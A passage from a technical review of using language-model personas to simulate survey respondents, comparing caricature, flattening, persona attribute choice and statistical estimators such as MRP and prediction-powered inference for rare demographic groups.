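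The raw error was highest for the most unusual pairs. These pairs also had the fewest respondents, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos subtracted the expected sampling noise. For Republican atheists, this reduced the error from 0.277 to 0.178, below the average for typical pairs. Across all pairs, the corrected error was slightly larger for typical pairs than for unusual ones (a rank correlation of 0.13).

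However, subtracting the whole noise floor can remove too much, as explained earlier. The true error for Republican atheists should lie between 0.178 and 0.277. For the average pair, which had a raw error of 0.238 and a noise floor of about 0.060, the range is 0.178 to 0.238. These ranges overlap too much to show which error is larger. Squared distances would give a clearer answer.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the analysis without any correction on groups of at least 100 people and still found almost no relationship (0.04). This is better evidence, but the minimum excludes groups as rare as Black Republicans. The error shared by all personas is also such a large part of the total that it could hide a penalty for unusual ones. A large penalty is therefore unlikely for moderately unusual groups but remains uncertain for the rarest.

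Rennard and Xypolopoulos suggest that sampling noise may explain earlier reports of a penalty, including the one by Liu and colleagues. But it can't explain the penalty Liu and colleagues reported, because their score doesn't use the distribution of human answers. They used survey data only to determine which opinions counted as unusual for large groups such as liberals or women.

The difference in personas is a more likely explanation. A model may ignore a stated opinion that conflicts with someone's demographics, yet be no worse than usual at guessing the opinions of people with a rare mix of demographics. This matters for personas that include attitudes as well as demographics, because people often hold opinions that don't fit the stereotype. Liu and colleagues calculated that 44.5% of liberals and conservatives in a Pew survey held at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with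 the other side.

### Caricature and flattening

Critics of silicon sampling often say that models caricature groups or flatten them. These can be opposite errors, because a caricature makes a group too different from everyone else, while flattening can mean either that groups look too similar to each other or that people within a group agree too much.

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, give caricature a precise definition for written answers, with two conditions:

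1. **Individuation.** A classifier can distinguish the persona's text from what the model writes on the same topic as an unspecified "person".
2. **Exaggeration.** The text resembles what the model writes as the persona when given no topic, more than a response to the topic should.

To measure exaggeration, they find the words that best distinguish text about the persona from text about the topic, and use them to define an axis between the two. If c is a text's average similarity to the persona end of this axis, the score is

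(c for the simulation − c for an unspecified person on the topic) / (c for the persona with no topic − c for an unspecified person on the topic).

An answer that scores 0 is no more about the persona's identity than anyone else's answer would be, and one that scores 1 is as much about identity as if no topic had been given. When GPT-4 wrote about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, for example, it focused on issues of identity. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was most prone to caricature when the persona belonged to a political group or a marginalised racial or ethnic group, and when the topic was general and uncontroversial.

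Both conditions compare the model only with itself, so a high score does not show that real people would write differently. A persona can also be less of a caricature and still be harder to simulate. In the study by Liu and colleagues, unusual personas had lower exaggeration scores than usual ones (0.114 versus 0.146), even though the models got their opinions wrong more often. Stating an opinion that contradicts a stereotype probably pushes the text away from that stereotype, but not always far enough.

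The best-known study of flattening is *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024), which covered 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities. According to *StereoTales* (2026), it found that models misportray and flatten groups even when they match the average. A model that matches a group's average may therefore still fail to reproduce the disagreement within that group.

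Rennard and Xypolopoulos found too much disagreement within simulated groups and concluded that flattening happens between groups. Their readout probably explains the excess disagreement, as described earlier. Their conclusion about differences between groups also needs qualifying, because GPT-4o-mini's shifts were larger than the real ones in 80% of 429 comparisons, each for one attribute value in one survey wave. Some of that excess must be random variation, but it is hard to describe these groups as too similar. The model did flatten the contrast between attributes that matter a lot and attributes that matter little.

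The climate study shows both kinds of error in the same set of answers. With other attributes held constant, Kim and colleagues found these differences in concern:

| Comparison | Real people | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +0.043 | +0.021 |
| Hispanic compared with white | +0.044 | +0.033 |
| Liberal compared with moderate | +0.091 | +0.061 |
| Black compared with white | +0.025 | +0.055 |
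| Very conservative compared with moderate | −0.177 | −0.254 |

The models understated the first three differences and exaggerated the last two. Kim and colleagues describe the overall pattern as compression towards the average, but that description would be misleading for very conservative people, because the models overstated their difference from moderates by more than 40%. Making every group more distinctive, or every group less distinctive, would therefore fix some of these errors and worsen others.

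### Does instruction tuning cause the uneven errors?

Occhipinti and colleagues identify instruction tuning as a possible source of the uneven errors. In their 11 base models, personas improved the average match with every group. In the tuned versions, personas improved it for white annotators, men, and people with a high-school or college education, but reduced it for Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. However, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that base models neglected race and religion about as much as tuned ones did.

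Occhipinti and colleagues measured whether adding a persona brought a model's answers closer to a group's, whereas Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured how often a model followed one attribute over another. They compared this with how often that attribute mattered more to real people. A base model could therefore give race too little weight when it is combined with other attributes and still match a group better when a persona mentions race.

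Each measure has a flaw that affects the comparison. Random choices between attributes would produce the same apparent neglect of race before and after tuning, as explained earlier. Changes in match depend on the model's starting point, and base models had more room to improve because their ratings started further from people's. Their probabilities were also spread almost evenly over the five ratings. To check whether this spread created the gains, Occhipinti and colleagues scored only the most likely rating, and 10 of the 11 base models still improved. But this check does not remove the effect of a default rating that is too high. On offensiveness, base models started too high and most personas lowered their ratings, which would improve the match whether or not the changes reflected anything about the group.

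Comparing personas with each other avoids this problem, because the model's starting point cancels out. From the published averages, the differences are:

| Comparison | Task | Real people | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus white | Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| | Politeness | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| | Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Women minus men | Offensiveness | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
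| | Politeness | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.011 |
| | Intimacy | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

The tuned models produced larger differences between groups than the base models in all six rows. This brought them closer to real people on intimacy but further away on offensiveness and politeness. On politeness, the base models already had the racial difference in the wrong direction, and the tuned models exaggerated it. Tuning therefore seems to strengthen the effects of race and gender whether or not they are accurate. This may be partly because tuned models concentrate their probability on one or two ratings, so their average moves further when the most likely rating changes.

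The two studies' findings could also both be correct if tuning strengthened the effects of both attributes in a persona by the same factor. The model would still follow the same attribute, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos would find no change, but the match with some groups could get worse. Both studies included the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers could test this explanation by calculating both measures from the same set of answers.

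## How many attributes to give, and which

In the available tests, adding more demographic facts to a persona, such as age, education, income or religion, helps little on average and sometimes makes the simulation worse. Personas that include a person's earlier answers to related questions do better, but nobody seems to have tested them on groups defined by several attributes, such as Black Republican women.

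### Trying every combination

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, had five open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, predict how a person with given attributes would respond to a text. Four of the five tasks involved rating the text for toxicity, sentiment, politeness or offensiveness, and the fifth involved naming the emotion in an account of an event. The datasets recorded between five and nine attributes of each human annotator, and the researchers tried every possible set of these attributes, from 31 to 511 sets per dataset.

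For the four rating tasks, the score was a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the model's and the annotator's rating) / (the same gap if the ratings were paired at random).

Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. Here are some of the results:

| Task and model | No attributes | Best set of attributes | All attributes |
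|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral 7B | 0.276 | 0.323 (LGBTQ status, politics) | 0.271 |
| Toxicity, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.157 | 0.294 (age, LGBTQ status, importance of religion) | 0.240 |
| Sentiment, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.347 | 0.350 (gender) | 0.281 |
| Politeness, Gemma 3 12B | 0.372 | 0.411 (occupation) | 0.393 |
| Politeness, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.349 | None beat 0.349 | 0.239 |
| Offensiveness, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.205 | 0.256 (race) | 0.205 |

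Kamruzzaman and colleagues conclude that agreement peaks with one to three attributes and that the full set never helps. Their detailed results are less tidy. There were 25 pairings of a model with a task. The best result came from giving no attributes in 12 of them, one to three attributes in 11, and four or five in the other two. (One of the 11 is doubtful, because the paper gives two different baselines for Mistral on offensiveness.)

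The full set of attributes never gave the best results, but it sometimes helped. It significantly improved on the baseline for Qwen on toxicity and for Gemma on politeness, and it raised Mistral's accuracy at naming emotions from 48% to 60%.

### Why the full set never comes first

Comparing the best set of each size puts the full set at a disadvantage. With eight attributes, there are eight sets of one, 28 sets of two, 56 sets of three and 70 sets of four, but only one set of eight. The best of 70 sets will usually score higher than a single set, even if the number of attributes makes no difference.

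Suppose kappa averages 0.27 for sets of every size and varies independently from set to set with a standard deviation of 0.02. On average, the best single attribute would score about 0.30, the best set of four about 0.32, and the full set 0.27. These figures are invented, and real sets overlap, so their scores are not independent. But the example shows that chance alone can produce a gap as large as the one for Mistral on toxicity.

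A fairer test would compare the average score for each size. Kamruzzaman and colleagues don't publish averages for the intermediate sizes, but they do give the result for every single attribute. We can therefore compare the full set with the average single attribute:

| Task | Models for which the full set did better | Models for which it did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 5 | 0 |
| Sentiment | 0 | 5 |
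| Politeness | 2 | 3 |
| Offensiveness (one tie) | 3 | 1 |
| Emotion | 4 | 1 |

Compared with one attribute picked at random, the full set did better in 14 cases and worse in 10, so giving every attribute does not generally make the results worse.

The number of attempts doesn't explain everything, though. The best results on toxicity tended to come from sets of three or fewer attributes, even though sets of about four had the most attempts. On sentiment, the full set did worse than each attribute alone for three of the five models. Long personas evidently reduce agreement on some tasks. Sentiment may be unusual, since the annotators were all at least 50 and rated sentences about old or young people.

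The scores for the best attribute sets are probably too high. Kamruzzaman and colleagues appear to have used the same annotations to choose the best set and to score it, and their significance tests don't correct for the number of sets tried. Mistral's gain from 0.276 to 0.323 would therefore probably be smaller on new texts.

Personas look less useful overall if we don't select particular attributes. Giving the model a single attribute worked better, averaged across attributes, than giving it no persona in only four of the 25 cases, and giving it the full set did so in five. But these were small models rating texts, and larger models answering surveys might make better use of the same attributes.

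### What makes an attribute useful

Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that an attribute's influence on people's ratings was not a reliable sign of whether including it helped the models. They measured influence with a regression that predicted each rating from the annotator's attributes alone. None of the 25 correlations between this influence and the benefit to the models was statistically significant.

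They propose considering two other properties together. An attribute is learnable if a simple classifier can predict ratings well when it can weigh each word differently for each group, such as women and men. It is coherent if the groups respond to the same words in similar ways. On toxicity, race and LGBTQ status were both fairly learnable and were the most coherent, and LGBTQ status appeared in all five best combinations for Llama, Qwen and Mistral. On offensiveness, the more learnable attributes tended to give worse results in four of the five models, which the researchers explain by a lack of coherence. These correlations are weak evidence because that task had only five attributes.

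A persona describes either a woman or a man, so it never has to match how both groups respond. The argument for coherence, that no single persona can match groups that respond to words in opposite ways, therefore doesn't apply here. If women and men respond differently, stating someone's gender should be more useful, provided that the model has learned the difference.

The measure of coherence also seems biased against attributes with two main values. The classifier learns a shared weight for each word and then an adjustment to that weight for each group. Suppose a word raises women's ratings by 5 units and men's by 3. If the shared weight is 4, the adjustments are +1 and −1, so the groups appear to disagree even though the word affects both in the same direction. This could explain why the correlations between women and men, between parents and non-parents, and between Hispanic and non-Hispanic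 annotators were negative on all five tasks.

Some of the results also go against the theory. Gender had the least coherent signal on sentiment, yet it was the best attribute for Llama and did the least damage to Gemma's performance. For emotions, country and field of study were both more learnable and more coherent than age. But adding country reduced Gemma's accuracy from 73% to 47%, and adding field of study reduced it to 42%, while adding age reduced it only to 69%. Kamruzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that these two properties do not determine which attributes a model can use. For now, it is safer to choose by testing the candidates on some of the human data and checking the best one on the rest.

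Demographic facts may also contain too little information to help much. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used regression to predict annotations from facts about the annotators, and found that these facts explained less than 10% of the variance in many tasks. Even at 10%, the best prediction from these facts would correlate with the annotators' ratings at only about 0.32 (√0.10). Where the facts explained little, putting them in a persona also had little effect. Hu and Collier therefore recommend running the regression on a small human sample before paying for a large simulation.

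An attribute that explains little of the variance between individuals can still be useful for estimating a group's opinion. If 60% of one group and 40% of another group of equal size agree with a statement, group membership explains only 4% of the variance. A simulator that ignored the attribute but was otherwise accurate would estimate 50% for both groups, which is wrong by ten points for each.

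### Choosing attributes for each question

The best attributes depend on the question. Religion probably predicts someone's view of abortion better than their view of bus fares. Fröhling and colleagues tested six ways of choosing five attributes for each question. They used the US and German general social surveys and the World Values Survey samples from both countries. From each survey, they took ten questions on which respondents largely agreed and ten on which respondents were divided. Six Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, answered as each respondent.

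The candidate attributes were the respondent's answers to the rest of the survey, so they included attitudes and habits as well as demographics. The six methods were:

- the five answers most correlated with the target question
- the five most useful to a random forest, a standard statistical predictor
- the five questions closest in wording
- the five questions on which respondents disagreed most
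- the model's own choice of five
- the five that the model scored highest when rating each one's importance separately

The two methods based on statistical relationships in the survey, correlation and the random forest, matched the real answers most closely, ahead of both methods that relied on the model's judgement. This ranking held across both model families and all four surveys. The smaller models were also inconsistent. When asked repeatedly for five attributes, the smallest models named the most popular attribute in only about 15% of runs, compared with 57% for Llama 3.3 70B.

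Using correlations to choose attributes requires real answers to the target question. If nobody has asked the question before, a researcher has to find a similar one and hope that the same attributes matter. Fröhling and colleagues always used five attributes and didn't try a random five or the whole survey, so their study is evidence about which attributes to give but not about how many.

They did find that personas worked better on questions that divided people, while models without a persona did better on questions where people agreed. A model asked the same question repeatedly tends to give the majority answer each time, which is nearly right when almost everyone shares it and badly wrong when opinion is evenly split. Personas make the model's answers vary. On questions with broad agreement, that variation can move the answers away from a default that was already close.

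However, personas would also make the answers more varied if they caused the wrong simulated people to disagree. Fröhling and colleagues compared only the overall distribution of answers for each survey, and Doudkin's experiments showed that a good match between overall distributions doesn't establish that the model used the personas correctly.

A longer persona can evidently help or hurt, depending on what it contains. Fröhling and colleagues cite work by Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) in which irrelevant details (names and favourite colours) lowered performance on objective tasks by up to 30 percentage points. They also cite Xie and colleagues (2026), who found that adding attributes made simulated survey data more realistic.

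### Past answers and interviews

People with the same demographics often disagree, so a persona needs other information to tell them apart. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) added people's past Pew survey answers to their personas, which raised accuracy on new questions by up to seven percentage points compared with demographics and ideology alone. According to Fröhling and colleagues, a person's three most relevant past opinions worked about as well as their demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions combined.

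Interviews can provide even more detail. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared simulations based on interviews, participants' survey answers, short persona descriptions and demographics. Fröhling and colleagues report that interviews best predicted participants' answers and that survey answers worked similarly well. Performance dropped significantly when the model had only age, gender, race and ideology. Information about a person's views seems to be what matters, whether it comes from a conversation or a questionnaire.

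*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) measured the benefit of more detailed personas for simulating attitudes to retirement. When personas included about 175 of a respondent's earlier answers, the total variation distance (TV) between simulated and real answers was 29% lower on average than when they included seven demographic facts. The more detailed personas still gave too many middling answers. They also answered questions about financial knowledge correctly too often, whereas real respondents make mistakes or say that they don't know.

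Information about a person's behaviour isn't always relevant, even when there is a lot of it. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys. For each demographic group, they averaged 30 personas' estimates of the answers to a survey. On the General Social Survey, the average error (TV) was 0.169 with film reviews and 0.163 with shopping histories. Stating only the attribute that defined the group, such as being male, gave a lower error of 0.151.

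Part of the problem was that Claude had to guess the demographics of the people behind the data, so some personas were in the wrong group. For the personas based on other surveys, Lee and colleagues could correct this using the respondents' true demographics. The correction reduced the error in all 12 comparisons, but the error was lower than with a single stated attribute in only six.

Answers to the same survey worked better. Lee and colleagues wrote personas from 80% of the General Social Survey questions and each respondent's true demographics, then tested them on the other 20%. They did this with three different splits of the questions:

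| Split | One stated attribute (TV) | Persona from 80% of answers (TV) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.131 | 0.111 |
| Second | 0.147 | 0.139 |
| Third | 0.169 | 0.153 |

These reductions of 5% to 15% are modest given how much data the simulation used, though the benefit was largest for the smallest groups in a separate breakdown. A poll of 30 randomly chosen members of a group would have an expected TV of about 0.10 on a question with three equally popular answers. Asking 30 people the question would probably have been at least as accurate as simulating 30 people from most of their survey answers, so the simulation is useful mainly when researchers can no longer ask.

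A longer prompt can also improve a simulation without adding any information about real people. Kumagae and Kaneko normally showed the model up to three of the answers it had already given as the simulated respondent. When they showed it all of them, the simulated respondents came closer to covering the range of real respondents in all 12 model-survey pairings. Since the model had written those answers itself, the gain probably came from making each simulated person more consistent. Studies of rich personas need to separate this effect from the value of what the person actually said, for example by giving the model someone else's answers as a control.

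### Why richer personas can help when more demographics do not

These gains may seem to conflict with Rennard and Xypolopoulos's finding that accuracy did not improve as personas went from one demographic attribute to three. GPT-4o-mini's average error rose, though noisier survey estimates could explain much of the increase. Error also rose for GPT-4o, a better model, from 0.171 with one attribute to 0.188 with two, and for Mistral 7B, a worse one, from 0.329 with one attribute to 0.356 with three.

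The studies measured different things. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos added an attribute, they also changed the group they compared the model with, for example from all Republicans to Black Republicans. The comparison of retirement attitudes kept the same respondents and gave the model more information about them. An extra attribute may therefore have helped slightly even if the error stayed flat across different groups. Real groups become more distinctive with each attribute, so a model that ignored the additions should become slightly less accurate, and a small benefit could offset that loss. To measure the benefit directly, researchers could simulate Black Republican women from party alone, then from party and race, then from all three attributes, and compare each version with the same women's answers.

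Richer personas also contain a different kind of information. Someone's race, age and income are only loosely related to their view of a particular policy, and a model may give age and income too little weight. Their answer to a similar question is much more closely related to that view, so a model that uses only one or two facts could still improve a great deal if one of them is the right past answer. Richer personas could therefore improve accuracy even if models still combine race and party badly.

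None of these studies shows whether rich descriptions improve estimates for groups defined by several attributes. Lee and colleagues scored only groups with one attribute and left combinations to future work. Fröhling and colleagues scored whole populations, and Kamruzzaman and colleagues pooled all the annotators in each dataset. Kumagae and Kaneko scored groups with up to eight attributes, but used simulated answer histories. Rennard and Xypolopoulos say that personas based on interviews or backstories might combine attributes differently, but they did not test this.

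Researchers could test this with existing surveys. For the larger combination groups, they could write one set of personas from demographics and another from each member's past answers, then score both on questions left out of the personas. For the rarest groups, researchers using detailed personas would again face the original difficulty, because they would have to find and question the people whose answers go into them. A thousand simulated respondents based on detailed personas of 30 Black Republicans would still reflect the views of only 30 people.

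## Estimating a rare group's opinion from human data

A survey with 30 Black Republicans also has many more Black respondents and many more Republicans, whose answers can help researchers estimate the smaller group's opinions. Researchers can use those answers alone or combine them with a language model's. The simplest method needs no language model, and it was far more accurate than GPT-4o-mini on the Pew questions.

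### Adding up real single-attribute figures

The additive prediction for Black Republicans is the distribution for Black people plus the one for Republicans, minus the population's. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested it as an estimator on about 336,000 combinations of a pair of attributes and a question:

| Estimate for the pair | Average error (TV) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's answer for the pair | 0.238 |
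| Additive rule, using GPT-4o-mini's single-attribute answers | 0.247 |
| Additive rule, using real single-attribute figures | 0.062 |

The last two rows use the same rule, so they differ only because of the figures put into it. GPT-4o-mini's answers for Black people and for Republicans are already wrong, and adding them exactly does not correct them. Part of the reason is that all personas share an error P, which the additive rule leaves in full. If the errors for the two groups are P + a and P + b, the rule gives an error of (P + a) + (P + b) − P = P + a + b. Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that collapse currently reduces accuracy by almost nothing. It would start to matter if models got the single-attribute groups right.

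However, GPT-4o-mini's error of 0.238 is easy to beat. Real single-attribute groups differ from the population by only 0.04 to 0.09 on average, so using the national result for every pair would almost certainly have given a lower error too.

The error of 0.062 is also somewhat understated, because the same people's answers go into both the prediction and the result it has to match. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos made the prediction from a random half of the respondents and tested it on the other half, the error rose to 0.106. This is still below 0.134, the average distance between the two halves' answers for the same pair, so they conclude that shared respondents do not explain the rule's success.

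That conclusion seems right, but a comparison between two halves contains the noise of both, so a perfect prediction would score only about 0.134/√2 = 0.095. The additive rule did slightly worse, at 0.106. If its own error is independent of the sampling noise, that error is roughly √(0.106² − 0.095²) ≈ 0.05, about half the error expected from a poll of 30 people on an evenly split three-option question.

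So when a survey has already asked a question, adding up the published figures gives a better first estimate than simulating the group. But 0.05 is an average error, and the rule can be much further off when two attributes rarely occur together, as with Black Republicans. It also doesn't use the 30 Black Republicans' own answers.

### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is the standard way to estimate opinion in small groups, and it can use all of these answers. It has three steps.

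1. **Fit a regression to everyone's answers.** In the version that Gao and colleagues describe, the log-odds that a person says yes are an overall level plus an effect for each of the person's attributes, such as race, party, gender and age.
2. **Estimate every cell.** The regression gives a probability for each combination of attributes, including combinations with no respondents.
3. **Weight the cells by population.** The estimate for a larger group S is Σ Nⱼθⱼ / Σ Nⱼ, summed over the cells in S, where θⱼ is the estimate for cell j and Nⱼ is the number of people in the population who belong to it.

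The first step, a regression, uses data from larger groups to estimate the opinions of small ones. The effect of being Black comes from all Black respondents and the effect of being a Republican from all Republicans, so the regression can give an estimate for Black Republican women over 65 even if the survey included none. It resembles the additive rule but does not count overlapping attributes twice or produce negative shares.

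The regression also limits how much small samples can affect the results. For example, it treats the effects of the age groups as draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. If age groups barely differ, the spread is small and the model pulls all the age effects towards zero. It pulls hardest on groups with few respondents. Statisticians call this partial pooling because it is a compromise between estimating each group separately and giving every group the same estimate.

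The basic model has no interactions, so it uses the 30 Black Republicans only to help estimate the separate effects of race and party. Ghitza and Gelman's version, described earlier, adds terms for combinations. Suppose the separate effects imply that 40% of Black Republicans support a policy, but 60% of the 30 respondents do. Suppose also that interactions typically move a group by about 5 points. The standard error of a share based on 30 people is about 9 points. As in the MAIHDA method described earlier, the weight on the group's own answers is then roughly

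5² / (5² + 9²) ≈ 0.23,

and the estimate is 40 + 0.23 × 20 ≈ 45%. With 300 respondents the weight would be about 0.75 and the estimate 55%. (The real calculation uses log-odds, but the logic is the same.)

The third step corrects for a sample with the wrong mix of people. For example, 50% of Black Republicans under 40 might worry a lot about paying their bills, compared with 40% of those aged 40 to 64 and 20% of those over 64. If these age groups make up 30%, 45% and 25% of all Black Republicans, the estimate for the whole group is the weighted average, 38%. A survey that mostly reached older people, with shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, would have given 29% without the correction. If the target group is a single cell, there is nothing to average, so the MRP estimate is the regression's estimate for that cell.

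MRP assumes that within each cell, the people who respond are like those who don't. Wu and Stephenson warn that the estimates can be biased if whether people respond depends on the answer they would give. If Black Republicans who distrust institutions avoid polls, for example, weighting by age and gender won't reveal their views. Wu and Stephenson also point out that empty cells need additional pooling, since their estimates come entirely from the model.

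### Borrowing from neighbouring groups

Standard MRP pulls a small age group towards the average of all ages. It would often make more sense to pull people in their late seventies towards people in their early seventies. Gao and colleagues do this with structured priors, which are assumptions about how the effects of neighbouring categories relate to each other. For age groups in order, the effect of group j is

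αⱼ ~ N(ραⱼ₋₁, σ²),

which means that it is expected to be ρ times the effect of the group just below it, give or take σ. If ρ = 0, neighbouring groups share no information. A random walk sets ρ = 1, so the expected effect is the same as the neighbour's.

In simulations with 51 states, 12 age groups and four income groups, Gao and colleagues varied how many people aged 61 to 80 responded. The random walk gave the least biased estimates for subgroups. It helps with attributes that have a natural order, such as age, income and education. Race, religion and party have no such order, or only a rough one, so the benefit for Black Republicans would come mainly from better estimates of the other attributes.

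### When nobody has counted the group

The third step requires the number of people in every cell. Census offices often withhold detailed tables for small areas to protect privacy, and they rarely ask about party. A researcher may therefore know how many Black people, women and Republicans live in an area, but not how many Black Republican women do.

*Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) reviews the usual ways to estimate how many people have a given combination of attributes. The crudest is to assume that the attributes are independent. If 12% of people are Black and 40% are Republicans, this gives an estimate of 4.8% for Black Republicans, but if only 10% of Black people are Republicans, the true figure is 1.2%. Raking does better by starting with the combinations found in a survey and repeatedly rescaling them until the totals for each attribute match the known ones. Another option is to predict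 the missing attribute, such as party, from attributes that the census does record. Raking and prediction both assume that the survey reflects the relationships between attributes correctly, and researchers usually have to assume that those relationships are the same everywhere in the country.

Marbach proposes reporting a range instead. The method finds the lowest and highest MRP estimates across all possible cell counts that agree with the known totals. Because the estimate is a weighted sum of the counts, standard linear programming software can find both exactly.

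Here is a small case with invented figures. In a district, 40% of people are Republicans and 30% are under 40, but nobody knows the share x who are both. The regression estimates support for a policy at 70% among young Republicans, 50% among older Republicans, 40% among other young people and 30% among everyone else. Overall support is then

0.7x + 0.5(0.4 − x) + 0.4(0.3 − x) + 0.3(0.3 + x) = 0.41 + 0.1x.

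Since x is between 0 and 0.3, support must be between 41% and 44%. The coefficient of x, 0.1, is the interaction between age and party in probabilities (0.7 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.3). If this interaction were zero, the missing counts would not affect the result, and the stronger it is, the more they matter.

Marbach applied the method to Swiss referendums. For selected referendums, the bounds were narrow enough to distinguish areas with high support from areas with low support. They were also often more accurate than ordinary MRP restricted to the attributes in the detailed census tables. The bounds cover only uncertainty about the counts and don't include sampling error.

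These results are for everyone living in an area. The share of Black Republicans in an area who agree is harder to bound, because it is the number who agree divided by the number of Black Republicans, and both are unknown. Marbach's method covers ratios only when the denominator is a known constant, so it would have to be extended to bound this share.

### Testing MRP against simulated answers

Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared MRP directly with simulated answers for 14 combinations of sex and age in a Korean survey of media use. The questions included whether people use YouTube or AI services. Kim drew small samples from the 8,675 respondents and tried to recover each group's figure in the full survey. Because the questions were yes-or-no, an error of one percentage point is a total variation distance (TV) of 0.01.

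| Respondents in all 14 groups | Error using each group's own answers | Error using MRP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.0 points | 8.8 points |
| 800 | 4.7 points | 3.0 points |

With 100 respondents, MRP was about as accurate as the groups' own answers would have been with 384.

Kim then removed all the respondents in one group at a time and estimated that group from the other 13. This is the situation in which simulation should be most useful. The simulated answers came from Gemini and from EXAONE, a Korean model. With 50 respondents, the errors were:

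| Method | Error for the missing group |
|---|---|
| MRP with Gemini's answers as an extra predictor | 8.3 points |
| EXAONE's answers, corrected for its errors on other groups | 9.5 points |
| Stronger MRP, with ordered ages and interactions | 9.9 points |
| MRP with EXAONE's answers as an extra predictor | 10.3 points |
| MRP | 11.1 points |
| EXAONE's answers as a fixed starting estimate | 14.4 points |

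The method in the last row starts from the simulated figure for each group and updates it with that group's real answers. A missing group has no real answers, so its estimate stays at the simulated figure. With 800 respondents, the estimate's error was still 14.4 points, while MRP's had fallen to 4.6.

Adding simulated answers to the regression as a predictor worked much better. The regression estimates from the observed groups how closely the simulated pattern follows the real one, and weights it accordingly. Gemini's answers can therefore help even if they are 20 points too high for every group, as long as they rank the groups well. Gemini's answers reduced MRP's error by 2.8 points with 50 respondents and by 0.9 points with 800. EXAONE's answers reduced it by less than one point.

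Kim preregistered the main comparison, in which simulated answers showed no reliable advantage over MRP, but built the stronger MRP and the versions with an extra predictor afterwards. The finding that simulated answers can improve MRP is therefore promising but needs replication. The test may also have been fairly easy for MRP, because when women in their twenties were missing, the data still included men in their twenties, who probably use media in similar ways. Data on Black Democrats and white Republicans may be less useful for estimating the opinions of Black Republicans.

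MRP's estimates were also less certain than its 95% intervals implied. The intervals contained the full survey's figure 86% of the time with 50 respondents and only 82% with 800. Kim found that using the previous year's full survey, with no new interviews, gave an error of just 3.7 points. For opinions that change slowly, an old survey with enough members of the group may be the best source available.

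### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Researchers can fine-tune a language model by training it further on real survey answers. An early example is the AI-augmented surveys of Kim and Lee (2023), who trained models on the General Social Survey to predict answers the survey had not collected.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) describes a version that trains on whole groups. The training data, called SubPOP, contain 3,229 Pew questions and the answer distributions of 22 groups. Training adjusts the model to reduce

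Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the real group that chose option i and qᵢ is the probability the model gives it. The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical. A model therefore gains nothing by putting all its probability on the most popular answer, as Llama 3.3 70B often did.

This kind of training could remove much of the error that all personas share. It is less likely to teach a model how attributes combine, since 22 groups can cover only a few of the 405 pairs in the Pew analysis. But if fine-tuning makes the single-attribute answers accurate, researchers could combine them with the additive rule themselves. This would be useful for questions that no survey has included, because there are no real figures to add. Nobody seems to have tested this approach.

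Fine-tuned models can still be far off on new questions. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, compared two kinds of fine-tuning with two kinds of persona. They tested four small models on three averages: how many calories people eat in a day, how people's standard of living compares with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. The errors are percentages of the true average:

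| Method | Calories | Living standards | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the same people's earlier answers | 7% | 34% | 63% |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 181% | 45% | 33% |
| Persona with demographics | 88% | 48% | 31% |
| Persona based on past answers | 82% | 50% | 20% |

Training on earlier answers worked well for calories, where the earlier survey had asked the same question. On the two opinion questions, neither kind of fine-tuning was consistently better than a persona. Two questions are too few to judge the method, and the Supreme Court figures may be wrong. Krsteski and colleagues report an error of 62% for random answers, but choosing evenly among four options would average 2.5, which is 30% below the real average of 3.57.

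### Correcting simulated answers with a few real ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) accepts that the model is wrong and uses real answers to measure by how much. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, recommend this approach for research that combines human participants with language models. The researcher needs n people who answered the question and a much larger file of N people whose attributes are known but whose answers are not. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both. The estimate is

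average prediction for the N people + average of (real answer − prediction) for the n people.

Suppose a model predicts that 70% of 10,000 Black Republicans support a policy. Among 30 who took a survey, the model predicts 22 supporters (73%), but only 15 (50%) support it. The correction is 50 − 73 = −23 points, and adding it to the original 70% gives an estimate of about 47%.

The model's overall bias cancels out because it affects both sets of predictions equally. The remaining adjustment corrects for chance differences between the 30 respondents and the whole group. The model predicts slightly more support among the respondents (73%) than in the group (70%), so the estimate is 47%, three points below the respondents' plain average of 50%.

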